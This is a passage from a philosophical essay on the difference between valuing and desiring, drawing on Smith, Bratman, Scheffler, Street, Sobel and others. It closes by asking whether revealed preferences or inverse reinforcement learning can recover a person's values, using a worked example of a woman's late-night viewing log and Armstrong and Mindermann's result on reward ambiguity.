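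Bratman's analysis also has trouble with people like Mara. Suppose she resolves that after eleven o'clock, wanting to watch another video won't count as a reason to watch it, but she breaks this rule most nights. At some point she no longer has a policy, only a good intention that she renews each morning, and we can't tell from the definition when this happens. Barak is difficult for a different reason, which is that Bratman requires a desire as well as a policy. Barak's policy might survive the depression, as a policy on loans survives months in which nobody asks for a loan, but his desire may have gone.

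### Caring how it fares

Samuel Scheffler objects that every analysis of valuing as a single attitude leaves out emotional vulnerability. Someone who values a friendship, for example, can be hurt by what happens to it. On his own account, which Mitchell-Yellin applied to the mountaintop, valuing something involves such emotions as well as the belief that it is valuable. The version that Jahn and Beck quote also requires a disposition to treat considerations about the thing as reasons when deliberating.

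Some thought experiments support Scheffler. Blaiklock (2023), in *Emotional Experience, Imagination, and Our Understanding of Evaluative Concepts*, discusses a creature imagined by Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni that makes evaluative judgements but has no emotions. They doubt that it understands the point of making them. Michelle Montague has a similar doubt about Data, an android in *Star Trek*, whom she takes to have no emotions. Blaiklock grants that such a creature might apply evaluative concepts correctly, and might even know that grief is appropriate after a death. But he argues that it wouldn't understand why grief is appropriate, because it has no idea what valuing something is like. His argument is about understanding, but it also counts against Smith's analysis of valuing. An emotionless creature that believed it had reason to protect a forest would value the forest on Smith's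 analysis but not on Scheffler's, and Scheffler's verdict seems more natural.

Emotions can also mislead, which is why Scheffler asks that the person experience them as merited. David Velleman makes a related proposal, which D'Arms (2014) tests in *Velleman on Reacting and Valuing*. Velleman holds that a reaction such as amusement becomes a valuing when the person's idea of what it makes sense to feel regulates it. D'Arms imagines a man who laughs at all the right moments while his attractive date tells a story. When he repeats the story to a friend the next day, he realises that it wasn't very funny and that she hadn't told it especially well. His amusement was sincere and made sense at the time, but the story wasn't funny even by his own standards. Conversely, a man may sit stony-faced through an excellent joke because he detests the person telling it.

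D'Arms locates a person's sense of humour in their more stable tendencies to find things funny. If that is right, Mara's laughter at a video one night is weak evidence that she values it, however hard she laughs. We would also want to know whether she still finds it funny later.

Barak is the hardest case for Scheffler because he has kept the belief but lost most of the other elements on Scheffler's list. Scheffler says only that valuing "involves" these elements. Whether Barak still counts as valuing depends on whether "involves" means that they make up valuing or that they usually accompany it.

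### Is there anything behind the pattern?

Jahn and Beck argue that this uncertainty runs through the whole debate, and they distinguish two positions. On what they call the surface account, to value something is to have, to a sufficient degree, the dispositions characteristic of valuing it. A disposition is what someone will do, or is likely to do, under certain conditions, just as sugar will dissolve in water. The relevant dispositions concern how a person acts, what she feels, and what she gives weight to when she deliberates. She doesn't need to have all of them. A woman who always forgets birthdays can still value her partnership, but not if too many of the dispositions are missing or very weak, and perhaps not if she never feels anything about it.

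On the layer account, to value something is to be in a mental state that represents it as valuable. This state normally causes the dispositions, which are therefore effects of valuing and evidence for it. The state could be a belief or something more like a desire, so the layer account covers a family of theories.

While Barak was well, both accounts implied that he valued his partnership, though for different reasons. Once he is severely depressed, the surface account implies that he no longer values it, but a layer theorist can take his sincere assertion as sufficient evidence that the underlying state is still there. In between, Barak and Abby talked about what was happening to them, and he could still make some effort. A layer theorist would probably say that he valued the partnership then. Surface theorists might disagree among themselves, because they would have to decide how much is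 enough to count as valuing and whether valuing comes in degrees.

Jahn and Beck consider the objection that depression only masks Barak's dispositions. If a drug lifted the depression and his old warmth returned, it would be natural to say that he had been disposed to be warm all along. They reply that a disposition to give Abby's needs weight differs from a disposition to give them weight *while not depressed*. Barak has lost the unqualified disposition, which they think is the one that matters for valuing. They admit that surface theorists could dispute this choice, and say the case would work as well with a man who was just worn down, not clinically depressed.

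The choice matters for Mara, who is disposed to watch videos when her phone is within reach, and to read and then sleep when it is in the kitchen. Both dispositions are real, so a surface theorist has to say how much each one counts before inferring what Mara values from her behaviour.

Smith's, Lewis's and Harman's analyses are most naturally read as layer accounts, though a philosopher who thinks beliefs and desires are themselves patterns of disposition could turn them into surface accounts. Jahn and Beck find that behavioural welfare economics also mostly assumes a layer account. Scheffler's account could be either kind. He concedes that readers who don't share some of his other views could drop the belief from his list and keep the dispositions, which would leave something close to a surface account. But an underlying state could also cause everything on his list. Part of his disagreement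 with the other theorists may therefore be a misunderstanding, since a layer theorist can agree that people who value things are emotionally vulnerable and treat the vulnerability as an effect of the underlying state.

Jahn and Beck don't say which account is correct. They compare the question with a dispute about belief. The standard example is a teacher who sincerely says that girls and boys are equally good at maths but consistently underestimates the girls. Eric Schwitzgebel, who thinks that beliefs are dispositions, says that she partly believes it and partly doesn't. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum say that she has two conflicting representations, one of which guides what she says and the other how she treats her pupils. Their account could explain her behaviour more deeply, provided that psychologists can find the two systems it assumes. Schwitzgebel's account is more useful for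 predicting how people will act. It also makes it harder for people to excuse their behaviour, because sincerely saying that they believe something isn't enough to establish that they do.

So the choice depends partly on what we want the concept for. Jahn and Beck add that, in the case of valuing, someone might adopt the surface account because she values honest self-examination, then apply the account to herself and discover that she only says she values self-examination.

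### What a record could settle

The table applies each definition to Mara, who judges that she has reason to read and none to watch another video at one in the morning, and to Barak at his most depressed. Jahn and Beck give the verdicts on Barak in the last two rows. The other verdicts follow from the definitions, though some less certainly.

| Account | Mara | Barak | What would be evidence of valuing |
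|---|---|---|---|
| Smith: believing that one has a normative reason | Values reading, not the late video | Still values the partnership, if his words express that belief | What she calmly says she has reason to do, and which means she accepts |
| Lewis: desiring to desire | Values reading, if she wants to keep wanting it; not the late video | Values it if he still wants to want closeness with Abby | Attempts to strengthen or get rid of her own desires |
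| Harman: a special kind of desiring | Undecided, since she desires both | Undecided | Unknown until someone specifies the kind |
| Bratman: a desire plus a policy of counting it | Values reading, if she wants to read and consistently lets that count in her plans | Doubtful, since the desire may have gone | What she gives weight to in planning, over many occasions |
| Scheffler: belief, emotions and deliberation together | Values reading only if she also cares how it goes | Doesn't value it, if every element is necessary | Emotions when the thing does well or badly, alongside what she says and how she deliberates |
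| Surface account | In between: she feels and deliberates like a reader but seldom reads | Doesn't value it | Patterns of action, feeling and deliberation, which would themselves be the valuing |
| Layer account | Values reading, if her judgement is the state in question | Can still value it | The same patterns and sincere statements, as signs of the state |

If a surface account is correct, a rich enough record of Mara's life could in principle settle what she values, because there would be no further fact to find. The record would have to include what she feels and how she deliberates, not just what she watches. Since dispositions cover situations that may never have come up, it would also have to support good predictions about, for example, evenings when the phone is in another room. Someone would still have to decide beforehand which dispositions count and how many are enough, because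 more data about Mara wouldn't settle that.

On a layer account, even a complete record of someone's behavior would only be evidence of what they value. Two people could behave alike for months while one still valued something the other had stopped valuing. One sincere sentence from Barak might outweigh half a year of silence and missed dinners. But that sentence is also only evidence, since he could be saying it out of loyalty or because he can't bear to think otherwise.

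For a Humean constructivist, Barak's reasons also depend on whether he still values the partnership. Suppose nothing else he values gives him a reason to answer Abby's messages. He then has a reason to answer them, even on days when he can't, only if he still values the partnership. I find it hard to believe that he lost this reason when he fell ill, and that counts in favour of either a layer account or a surface account that looks at how Barak would be if he were well. A program that learned only from his last six months of behaviour would be very unlikely to find the reason.

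## Do desires matter even when no judgement backs them?

Barak still judged that he had reason to answer Abby's messages when he had hardly any desire to. But many ordinary reasons seem to come from a desire with no judgement behind it. Someone who prefers salty caramel ice cream to vanilla apparently has a reason to order the caramel, even if she has never thought about her reasons. If so, Street's official answer, that only judgements count, leaves out reasons like hers.

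### Likings

*The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons* (Sobel 2019) begins with examples of people's tastes. One person loves a particular whisky, another prefers flannel pyjamas to cotton, and a third would rather sit in a room painted eggshell blue than canary yellow. Sobel says each of them has a reason to choose what she prefers, at least if she knows what the options are like, though the reason may be slight and other reasons may outweigh it. He calls this the Modest Claim and is surprised that so many philosophers reject it.

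Some reject this view because tastes are arbitrary. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* that a person might have started out with any set of desires, and that this arbitrariness undermines whatever authority the desires seem to have. Sobel replies that the worry comes from cases like the *Euthyphro*. God's liking for torture couldn't make torture right, because we are already confident that it is wrong whatever God likes. But nobody has that kind of confidence about which ice cream to prefer. A friend who asks what dessert to bring will treat your fondness for caramel as a reason to bring it, even if the fondness is arbitrary.

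Sobel is arguing against philosophers who think attitudes never make anything a reason, and Street isn't one of them. His examples of favouring attitudes include valuing as well as liking, wanting and craving. A review of his book *From Valuing to Value* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a similar list and explains that subjectivists of his kind trace reasons to attitudes that cannot be true or false. An argument against Street would also have to show that liking is enough by itself. Sobel provides most of that argument when he denies that a favouring attitude needs approval from a higher-order one. On his view, liking flannel can give someone a reason even if she doesn't also like the fact that she likes it. It is hard to see why she should have to judge that her liking is a reason, either.

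The constructivist can answer that people judge enjoyment to be worth having, and that the reason to buy flannel follows from this general judgement. The answer has one clear advantage. A recovering alcoholic may love the taste of whisky as much as ever and judge that the taste now counts for nothing, and many of us would take her word for it. (Sobel could say that whisky has stopped being a matter of mere taste for her.)

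It is less clear whether the general judgement can give someone a reason to choose a particular dish. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a customer in a café who judges both that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad and that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup. On Street's view, nobody can hold both judgements in full awareness, so the customer hasn't really made either, and neither can give her a reason. She therefore seems to have no reason to choose either dish, though both are tasty, filling and cheap.

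The Rome pattern doesn't take her from her earlier judgement that she ought to have some lunch to having soup, because it covers only necessary means and soup is only one way of having lunch. A broader rule that gave people a reason to take any sufficient means would have implausible results. Suicide would end someone's hunger, but most people firmly judge that this gives them no reason at all to kill themselves.

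The constructivist can avoid this difficulty by wording the general judgement carefully. If the customer judges only that she ought to get some enjoyment, the soup is again one means among many. But if she judges that her enjoying a thing is always some reason to have it, the soup falls under that judgement directly, as a particular lie falls under a rule against lying, and the constructivist needs no principle about means. This wording requires us to credit her with a rather abstract judgement that she may never have put into words. That is believable for a woman in a café, since a judgement can be a standing disposition, but not for a baby.

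### Infants and animals

A baby turns towards warm milk and screams in a cold bath without having any view about whether enjoyment is valuable. Sobel mentions children and animals only briefly, while arguing against philosophers who think that everyone likes pleasure because everyone recognises its value. He finds it simpler to suppose that evolution made sugar and sex attractive, since creatures that were indifferent to them left fewer descendants. If that best explains why other animals like these things, he sees no need for a more elaborate explanation for adult humans. The same argument counts against constructivists who think that every enjoyment depends on a judgement.

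Street's work could support a better reply. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she separates full judgement, which requires language and the ability to step back and question what one thinks, from what she calls unreflective valuing. For example, a bird may feel a pull towards feeding its chicks, and a chimpanzee may experience being groomed by another as calling for help in return. She describes these tendencies as early forms of evaluative judgement, but grants that the claims about chimpanzees need more testing.

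She defines pain as a sensation that the creature feeling it unreflectively takes to count in favour of whatever would stop it. In support, she mentions patients who say, after certain drugs or operations, that they feel the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. By her definition, they are no longer in pain. If pain is bad for the creature that feels it, its badness depends on this unreflective attitude, which a dog or a baby can have.

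So a constructivist can say that a scalded baby has a reason to pull its hand away. But Street writes that unreflective valuing, in its most basic form, might be no more than a conscious push or pull towards some behaviour. That describes Mara's urge to watch the next video rather well. If the theory is extended to count the baby's valuing as a source of reasons, it also counts Mara's urge, unless something else rules it out.

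Street's adults, unlike babies, can notice such a tendency, step back and decide to fight it. A natural way to allow for this difference is to say that an unreflective attitude counts unless the person judges against it. This rule is more natural than counting unreflective attitudes only in creatures that don't make judgements, which would oddly imply that a child who learns to talk loses all the reasons her likings had given her until she endorses each one. On this rule, a fondness for flannel gives an adult a reason without further thought, while the pull of the video at one in the morning gives Mara none. The rule doesn't equate valuing with judging, but it fits the wider use of "valuing" in Street's later work.

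Constructivists could instead deny that babies have reasons and say that the reasons to care for them come from what adults value. A father has reason to warm the bathwater because he values his daughter's comfort. This accounts for nearly everything people do for babies. But it also implies that if nobody cared about a particular baby, she could be in pain without anyone, herself included, having a reason to stop it, which is a serious objection to the view.

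### What Street's list concedes

Street's 2006 list of "evaluative attitudes" includes desires because she uses it to define realism, as the view that some evaluative truths hold independently of every attitude on the list. If the list left out desires, a philosopher who derived all reasons from bare desires would count as a realist. Including them therefore doesn't show that she had already given up the claim that only judgements count.

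In the constructivist view Street describes in the same paper, it is still judgements that must survive scrutiny, and they are tested against the person's other judgements. She can therefore put desires on the list without saying that each desire supplies a reason, but she does have to treat desires as evaluations of a sort, unlike tiredness or a cramp in the leg.

In one of Street's examples, a man with a broken leg takes a miracle drug that makes him enjoy the sensation in it. Street thinks he could correctly reason that losing this sensation counts slightly against letting the leg heal, but that he should let it heal anyway because he needs to walk. His enjoyment gives him a reason, even though a drug caused it. But he also judges that it gives him a reason, so the example doesn't show whether the enjoyment would do so without that judgement.

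### Seeming good and judging good

According to an old doctrine called the guise of the good, people see whatever they desire as good. If that is true of every desire, desiring and valuing could be weaker and stronger forms of one attitude, which would further weaken the contrast between them.

*Desires, Values and Norms* states the doctrine in terms of how things seem. On this version, it is part of the nature of desire that if someone desires to do something, doing it seems good to her, even if she doesn't believe it is good. Watson's squash player can know that hitting his opponent would be bad while it still seems good to him at that moment.

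The paper argues for a rival doctrine, taken from the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong, on which desires present their objects as things that *ought* to be. The "ought" needn't be moral, since wanting a glass of Burgundy doesn't feel like a duty. The argument is based on negation. Being obliged to stay is the same as being forbidden not to stay, and wanting to stay is likewise the same as being averse to not staying. Good and bad aren't related in this way, since it may be good that a stranger smiles at you without its being bad if he doesn't. Desire therefore seems to have the structure of an ought. If this is right, wanting is even closer to what Street describes, since her unreflective valuers experience things as "called for" or "demanded".

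T. M. Scanlon reaches a similar view of desire in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He says that a person has a desire, in one central sense, when her attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to count in favour of something. His example is someone who pores over the features of new computers in advertisements, while judging that he has no real use for one. Unlike Quinn's man with the radios, this person is drawn by features that seem to him to be reasons for getting a new computer.

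The computer enthusiast's case also shows how seeming differs from judging. Suppose he learns that the new model does nothing his old machine can't do. The advertised features may still seem to him to be a reason for buying it, and he makes no mistake if they do. If he had *judged* them to be a reason, the news would count against his judgement, and he would be at fault for ignoring it. Seemings, like wants, can also conflict without the person being at fault. The difference isn't one of degree, because even a stronger seeming carries none of the commitments that come with a judgement.

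The objection still has some force because judgements need a source, and Street herself says that many of them are reflective endorsements of tendencies we share with other animals. If someone is asked repeatedly why she thinks music is worth having, she will probably end up saying that it just strikes her that way. A desire can be evidence of a reason that the person hasn't yet acknowledged.

Scanlon thinks desires almost never do more than draw our attention to things, and that the reasons lie in those things. This makes matters of taste hard for him to explain, so he appeals to pleasure. According to Sobel, Scanlon admits that an experience is pleasant in the relevant sense only if the person wants it while she is having it. But Scanlon holds that the wanting only changes the experience, and that the changed experience provides the reason. Sobel objects that she might not like the changed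 experience, and it is hard to see why it would then give her a reason. If Sobel is right, liking caramel is part of what makes it worth ordering.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), a boy named Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that Jim is the property of Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm, and that helping him is theft. He sets off in a canoe to hand Jim over. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck means to tell the truth but says the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong and is too weak to do right. Much later he writes to tell Miss Watson where Jim is, then tears up the letter and expects to go to hell for it.

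Jonathan Bennett (1974) read this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Every reason Huck can put into words favours handing Jim over, and he has only a feeling against it. Bennett concluded that people should check their principles against their sympathies, since the principles may be bad. Nomy Arpaly (2003) thinks Huck deserves more credit than Bennett's reading suggests. On the raft he has come to see Jim as a person, and he apologises after playing a cruel trick on him. He is reluctant to betray Jim because of the same facts that make it wrong, although he would never describe it that way.

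Both readings make it harder to justify setting aside the motives a person disowns. But they could support two different claims: that Huck's sympathy is morally better than his judgement, and that it is more truly his own.

Street can accept that Huck did the better thing, since a reader who values freedom can judge this from her own standpoint. But whether Huck had a reason to do it depends on his standpoint, which includes more than respect for Miss Watson's rights. He had promised Jim not to tell, he isn't sorry that he apologised to him, and before tearing up the letter he remembers Jim standing his watch so that Huck could sleep. If these things are more central to what he values than a rule about property, the supposed duty to betray Jim doesn't withstand scrutiny, and Huck is wrong about his own reasons, like the traveller who doesn't know she needs a plane. He may even hold the rule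 only as Foot's letter-writer holds a rule of etiquette.

This is a good reply about the Huck of the novel, but it wouldn't work for every version of him. If he had only a reflex of pity and his whole outlook favoured slavery, Street's theory would imply that he had no reason to lie to the men. Most readers would still be glad that he lied, and many would say he had good reason to. Constructivists have to accept that he had none, just as they have to accept the result about Caligula.

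The second claim needs evidence about Huck. The fit between his sympathy and the promise, the apology and the memory of the night watches would be better evidence that the sympathy is his own than his regret would be. He feels bad after lying to the men, but reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. The fact that the sympathy is admirable doesn't settle the question either. A man might judge that his new neighbours are his equals but feel a flash of contempt, learned from his father, whenever he meets them. His contempt is as stubborn as Huck's sympathy and as opposed to his judgement, yet few people would call it the real him. Street imagines humans who had evolved more like lions, with males who felt strongly that killing other males' offspring was the thing to do. A man could have such an impulse very deeply and still have excellent grounds for disowning it.

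### What attracts us

Desires may matter to how well a person's life goes even if they give her no reasons. Many philosophers and economists think that people are better off the more their desires are satisfied, and Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, asks which desires count. He answers by distinguishing a mere disposition to try to get something (a behavioural desire) from genuine attraction, the same distinction that might fill out Harman's account of valuing. Anyone who acts voluntarily has a behavioural desire, whether or not the prospect appeals to her.

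He borrows an example from Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, a man longs to walk in the country, but he gets a note from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed, and with a sinking heart he visits the acquaintance instead. He chose the visit freely, so it is what he most wanted in the behavioural sense, even though it doesn't attract him at all.

Heathwood argues that only attractions bear on well-being. This helps with a case of Parfit's, in which someone makes you an addict and supplies the drug for life. Every morning you wake with a powerful desire for an injection that is neither pleasant nor painful, and you satisfy it. The addiction would do you a great deal of good if every satisfied desire counted, but it does you none if only attractions count and the injection never appeals to you.

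Heathwood's view gives a more surprising result for a man giving up smoking. For a month he craves cigarettes almost constantly, but he resists because he knows they cause cancer. He always does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, yet the month is miserable. In judging how his month went, Heathwood proposes to count the cravings, because they are real attractions, and leave out the desire to quit, even though the man's judgement supports quitting and he would gladly lose the cravings. By the same reasoning, watching the next video should do Mara some good as long as it really appeals to her, but that good has to be weighed against the lost sleep.

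Heathwood also assumes that whatever benefits a person gives her a reason. Mara would then have a reason to watch, regardless of her judgement. A constructivist can accept his whole account of well-being but reject that assumption. On this view, what Mara has reason to do about her well-being depends on how much she values it. Nearly everyone values their own well-being, so attractions usually affect a person's reasons by affecting how well she is doing. An ascetic who did not value his own comfort at all would have no reason to seek it, which some people find more troubling than others do.

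Attractions also change with judgements. In another of Heathwood's examples, two friends both badly want the last slice of pizza, and one gives it up by saying that she couldn't eat another thing. The slice appeals to her more than the sacrifice does, so she acts against her own interest. Heathwood adds that if she felt strongly enough that taking the slice was wrong, it would lose much of its appeal, and leaving it might be best for her too.

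### What a learner should keep

Mara's judgements alone would show a system that she values reading, but almost nothing about which books to suggest. She likes dry humour better than slapstick, but has never judged that she has reason to. Likings like this, which a person has neither examined nor rejected, decide most everyday choices, and a system that served her would have to count them without requiring a judgement behind them. It would have to treat pain and distress the same way. For babies, animals and people too ill to form a judgement, a system can learn only from likings and aversions.

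Desires that a person disowns need different handling. The smoker's cravings are no reason to hand him a cigarette, but a system that deleted them would lose evidence that he was having a dreadful month. Some disowned desires are also evidence that the person has misjudged his reasons. Huck said he ought to post the letter, and a system that went only by that judgement would have helped him do it. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, argues that people often fail to recognise what they currently care about. A careless young mountaineer who says that he couldn't care less about ending up in a wheelchair may be wrong about himself, and a shiver at the cliff edge might be the first sign that he does care.

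That leaves dispositions with neither attraction nor judgement behind them, such as opening an app while the kettle boils. A learner could discard these with little loss if it could identify them. But choices reveal only behavioural desires, as Heathwood points out, and people often choose things that don't attract them. In a log of taps and swipes, Mara's empty habit could look exactly like something she enjoys.

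## What can an AI infer from what a person does?

Economists worked with records of people's choices long before apps logged them, and many decided those records were all they needed.

### Preferences as patterns of choice

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers based on what they buy, with no claims about their pleasure or satisfaction. Older theories derived choice from preference, so that a shopper buys pears because she likes them better than plums. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory reverses the order and treats a preference as only a formal summary of how someone chooses. The choices must still be consistent. Under the basic condition, the weak axiom, a shopper who takes pears when she could have had plums must never take plums when she could have had pears.

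Samuelson explained the point of such summaries in his 1970 Nobel lecture. A ball rolls down a slope as if it were minimising some quantity, and physicists find that description useful, though nobody thinks the ball deliberates. Likewise, an economist can say that Mara acts as if she were maximising something, and Samuelson would not take this as a claim about how she deliberates. This is harmless as long as the economist only wants to predict what she will do. But we can't learn from the ball's path what would be good for the ball, and anyone who wants to use a summary of Mara's choices to decide what to do for her needs some further argument.

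Many economists identified preferences with the ranking implicit in people's choices, which would mean that nobody could choose what she didn't prefer. Hausman (2012), who criticises this view, quotes Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's remark that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" mean the same thing.

The economist Amartya Sen attacked the theory for two decades. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this is unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and he says the small one. The second replies that the first boy has nothing to complain about, because that is the one he got. The first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness while wanting the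 large one, so his choice wouldn't have revealed what he wanted.

Sen's best-known complaint, from *Rational Fools* (1977), is that economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect it to represent her interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. He wrote that someone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in Philosophy, et cetera's *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). He thought people often act from commitment, which can mean choosing what they expect to be worse for themselves. Understanding Society's *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes his description of choice as a possible compromise among many considerations, of which personal welfare is just one. The man who gives up his country walk to visit a depressed acquaintance fits this description, and nobody could recover his separate considerations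 from the fact that he went.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't even tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as her objectives, values or norms. Suppose a guest takes a biscuit when two are left on the plate, but takes nothing when only one is left. Her choices look inconsistent until we learn that she thinks it's rude to take the last one.

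### Why should an AI defer to choices?

A person's choices could still be the best available guide for a machine that serves her. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) grants that data on choices are accessible, that economists have studied revealed preferences thoroughly, and that a system tracking choices could respond in real time without waiting for instructions. One practical drawback is that people reveal preferences only about situations they encounter, so their choices provide little evidence about emergencies. Gabriel's main objection is that it isn't clear why revealed preferences should have any authority over what an AI does. Satisfying them is at best a very weak proxy for something that matters, such as happiness or autonomy.

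He gives three kinds of case. People choose things that harm them because of ignorance, addiction, a strong bias towards the present or a wish to hurt themselves. They have preferences about how others live, and some of these preferences are malicious. They also adapt to deprivation, so someone who has had few opportunities may ask for very little.

Replacing choices with valuings would help with the first kind of case, at least when people judge that they have no reason to do what harms them. It would help much less with the other two. Caligula values torture as well as choosing it, and a woman who has learned to expect little may also have come to value little. Gabriel holds that nobody can work out what people ought to do from what they do or believe, because they could be mistaken. A Humean constructivist can't accept all of this argument, because on the constructivist view, what Mara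 has reason to do does follow from what she values and the ordinary facts. The constructivist objects to using the viewing log only because Mara's behaviour isn't the same thing as her valuings.

AI researchers often overlook this difference. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. They trace this habit to revealed preference theory. They found the papers by searching for work from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential studies, mostly about learning from human feedback, so the sample probably overrepresents researchers who already worked with preferences.

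### From behaviour to a reward

If Mara has the same options every evening, she breaks the weak axiom by reading on Monday and watching videos on Tuesday. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, handles this inconsistency by allowing for mistakes in her choices. Engineers could instead train a program to copy Mara, but it would copy her mistakes too, and it might not work in situations she had never faced.

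The engineers first describe the situations a person can be in, the actions open to her and what each action leads to. For Mara, opening the app leads to a video and usually to another, while opening the novel leads to a chapter and an earlier bedtime. They then record what she does. Next they assume a model of how people choose based on the rewards. Finally, the program searches for the reward function that makes the recorded behaviour most probable under that model.

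The model of choice matters most. Early versions assumed that the person acts optimally. A common assumption now is Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as making the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × expected reward). The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. For two options A and B, with β set to 1, the probability of A is exp(R(A)) divided by exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)), which simplifies to

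$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(R(A) - R(B)))}$$

The probability that she picks A depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If they are equal, she picks A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, she picks A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%.

### Thirty evenings

Suppose that at eleven each night Mara can either watch another video or read a chapter, and she watches the video on 27 nights out of 30. Under the rule, the odds of her choosing the video equal exp(gap). Her observed odds are 27 to 3, so the best-fitting gap is ln(27/3), or about 2.2 in favour of videos.

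The figure has no unit, because a β of 2 and a gap of 1.1 would fit just as well. It is also a rough estimate, since the gap could plausibly lie between about 1 and 3.4 if the nights are independent. Three thousand nights in the same proportion would narrow this range to between 2.1 and 2.3.

More nights would not tell us what the 2.2 consists of, though. If Mara's values and some other motive both affect her choice, and their effects add up, we can infer only their sum from the log. An engineer who equates reward with what people value will still conclude that Mara values videos more, by 2.2.

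| What Mara values more | By how much | What else moves her | Total in favour of videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 2.2 | Nothing | 2.2 |
| Reading | 1 | An urge that adds 3.2 to videos | 2.2 |
| Reading | 10 | An urge that adds 12.2 to videos | 2.2 |
| Neither | 0 | A habit that adds 2.2 to videos | 2.2 |
| Videos | 5 | Guilt that adds 2.8 to reading | 2.2 |

For any possible log, every row gives the same probability, so the rows fit equally well however long the log is. In the last row, Mara grew up in a home where screens were considered sinful, and the motive she disowns is the guilt that sends her back to the novel. An assistant that accepted the first row would start the next video automatically, while one that accepted the second would offer to lock the app at eleven.

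An engineer might try to tell the rows apart by watching Mara in other circumstances. Suppose that when the phone is in the kitchen, she reads on 22 nights out of 30, or 73%. The second row explains this if the urge disappears when the phone is out of reach, since she values reading 1 more than videos. But the first row can explain it too. Perhaps Mara loves videos and hates getting out of bed, so the walk to the kitchen lowers the value of watching them by 3.2. Reading is then ahead by 1, which again predicts 73%.

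### Any reward fits any behaviour

The trouble with Mara's log is an instance of a general result. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function, R, and a "planner", p. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and lapses, so her behaviour is p(R). The paper assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and so has nothing more to learn from watching her.

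Even so, the observer can't recover R, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. For example, a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce Mara's actual behaviour. That planner fits her behaviour equally well whether she values reading, videos or counting blades of grass.

Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. The first is that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is best. This is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. The second arises when the record of behaviour covers too few situations, and more varied observation can resolve it. The ambiguity about the planner is worse, because further observation may not remove it and a machine that guesses wrongly can do great damage. Armstrong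 and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine does without knowing the true reward function, there is some reward function under which it falls short by at least half the largest possible amount.

A natural reply is that the planner in the proof is absurd. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and scientists cope by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test this reply with a standard measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any pair of planner and reward that fits Mara must contain enough information to generate her behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than a bare description of that behaviour. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum:

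- Mara values nothing, and her planner just produces what she does.
- She values exactly what she does at each moment, and she is perfectly rational.
- She disvalues exactly what she does at each moment, and she reliably picks the worst option.

A programmer could write any of them by adding a few lines to a description of Mara's behaviour. The second is uncomfortably close to strict revealed preference theory. It implies that she has never made a mistake, even when she opened the app while waiting for the kettle.

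If we take any planner and reward function that fit Mara's behaviour, even a sensible pair, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner first reverse the signs back. The behaviour is identical and the program is hardly any longer. So a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a plausible account of what Mara wants from one on which she wants the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right account is more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include facts like these, along with many debatable judgements about what counts as irrational. The conjecture seems likely, but nobody can prove it without first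 saying exactly what a reasonable account is. The sign-reversal argument doesn't depend on it, and is enough to show that simplicity can't determine which account is right.

The result also depends on the programming language, because in a contrived language the correct account could be the shortest program. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much either. The first absurd explanation is still not ruled out if running time counts as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but other bad explanations could meet that requirement by dividing their complexity between the two.

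### Breaking the tie

In Mara's table, the difference in value and the other motive must add up to 2.2. That is one equation with two unknowns, and getting a second from her behaviour requires an assumption about how behaviour relates to value. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they include views about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. If an engineer assumes that Mara doesn't mind getting up, and that the urge disappears when the phone is in the kitchen, the 22 nights of reading imply that she values reading more, by 1.

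People make assumptions like this whenever they judge that a friend is making a mistake, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. Conversation doesn't avoid the problem, because speech is also behavior. The planner that ignores every reward would also produce Mara's remark that she would like to read more. To use the remark as evidence, we have to assume that her sincere statements tend to match her judgments. That assumption is far easier to accept than the claim that she never errs, but the log doesn't contain it.

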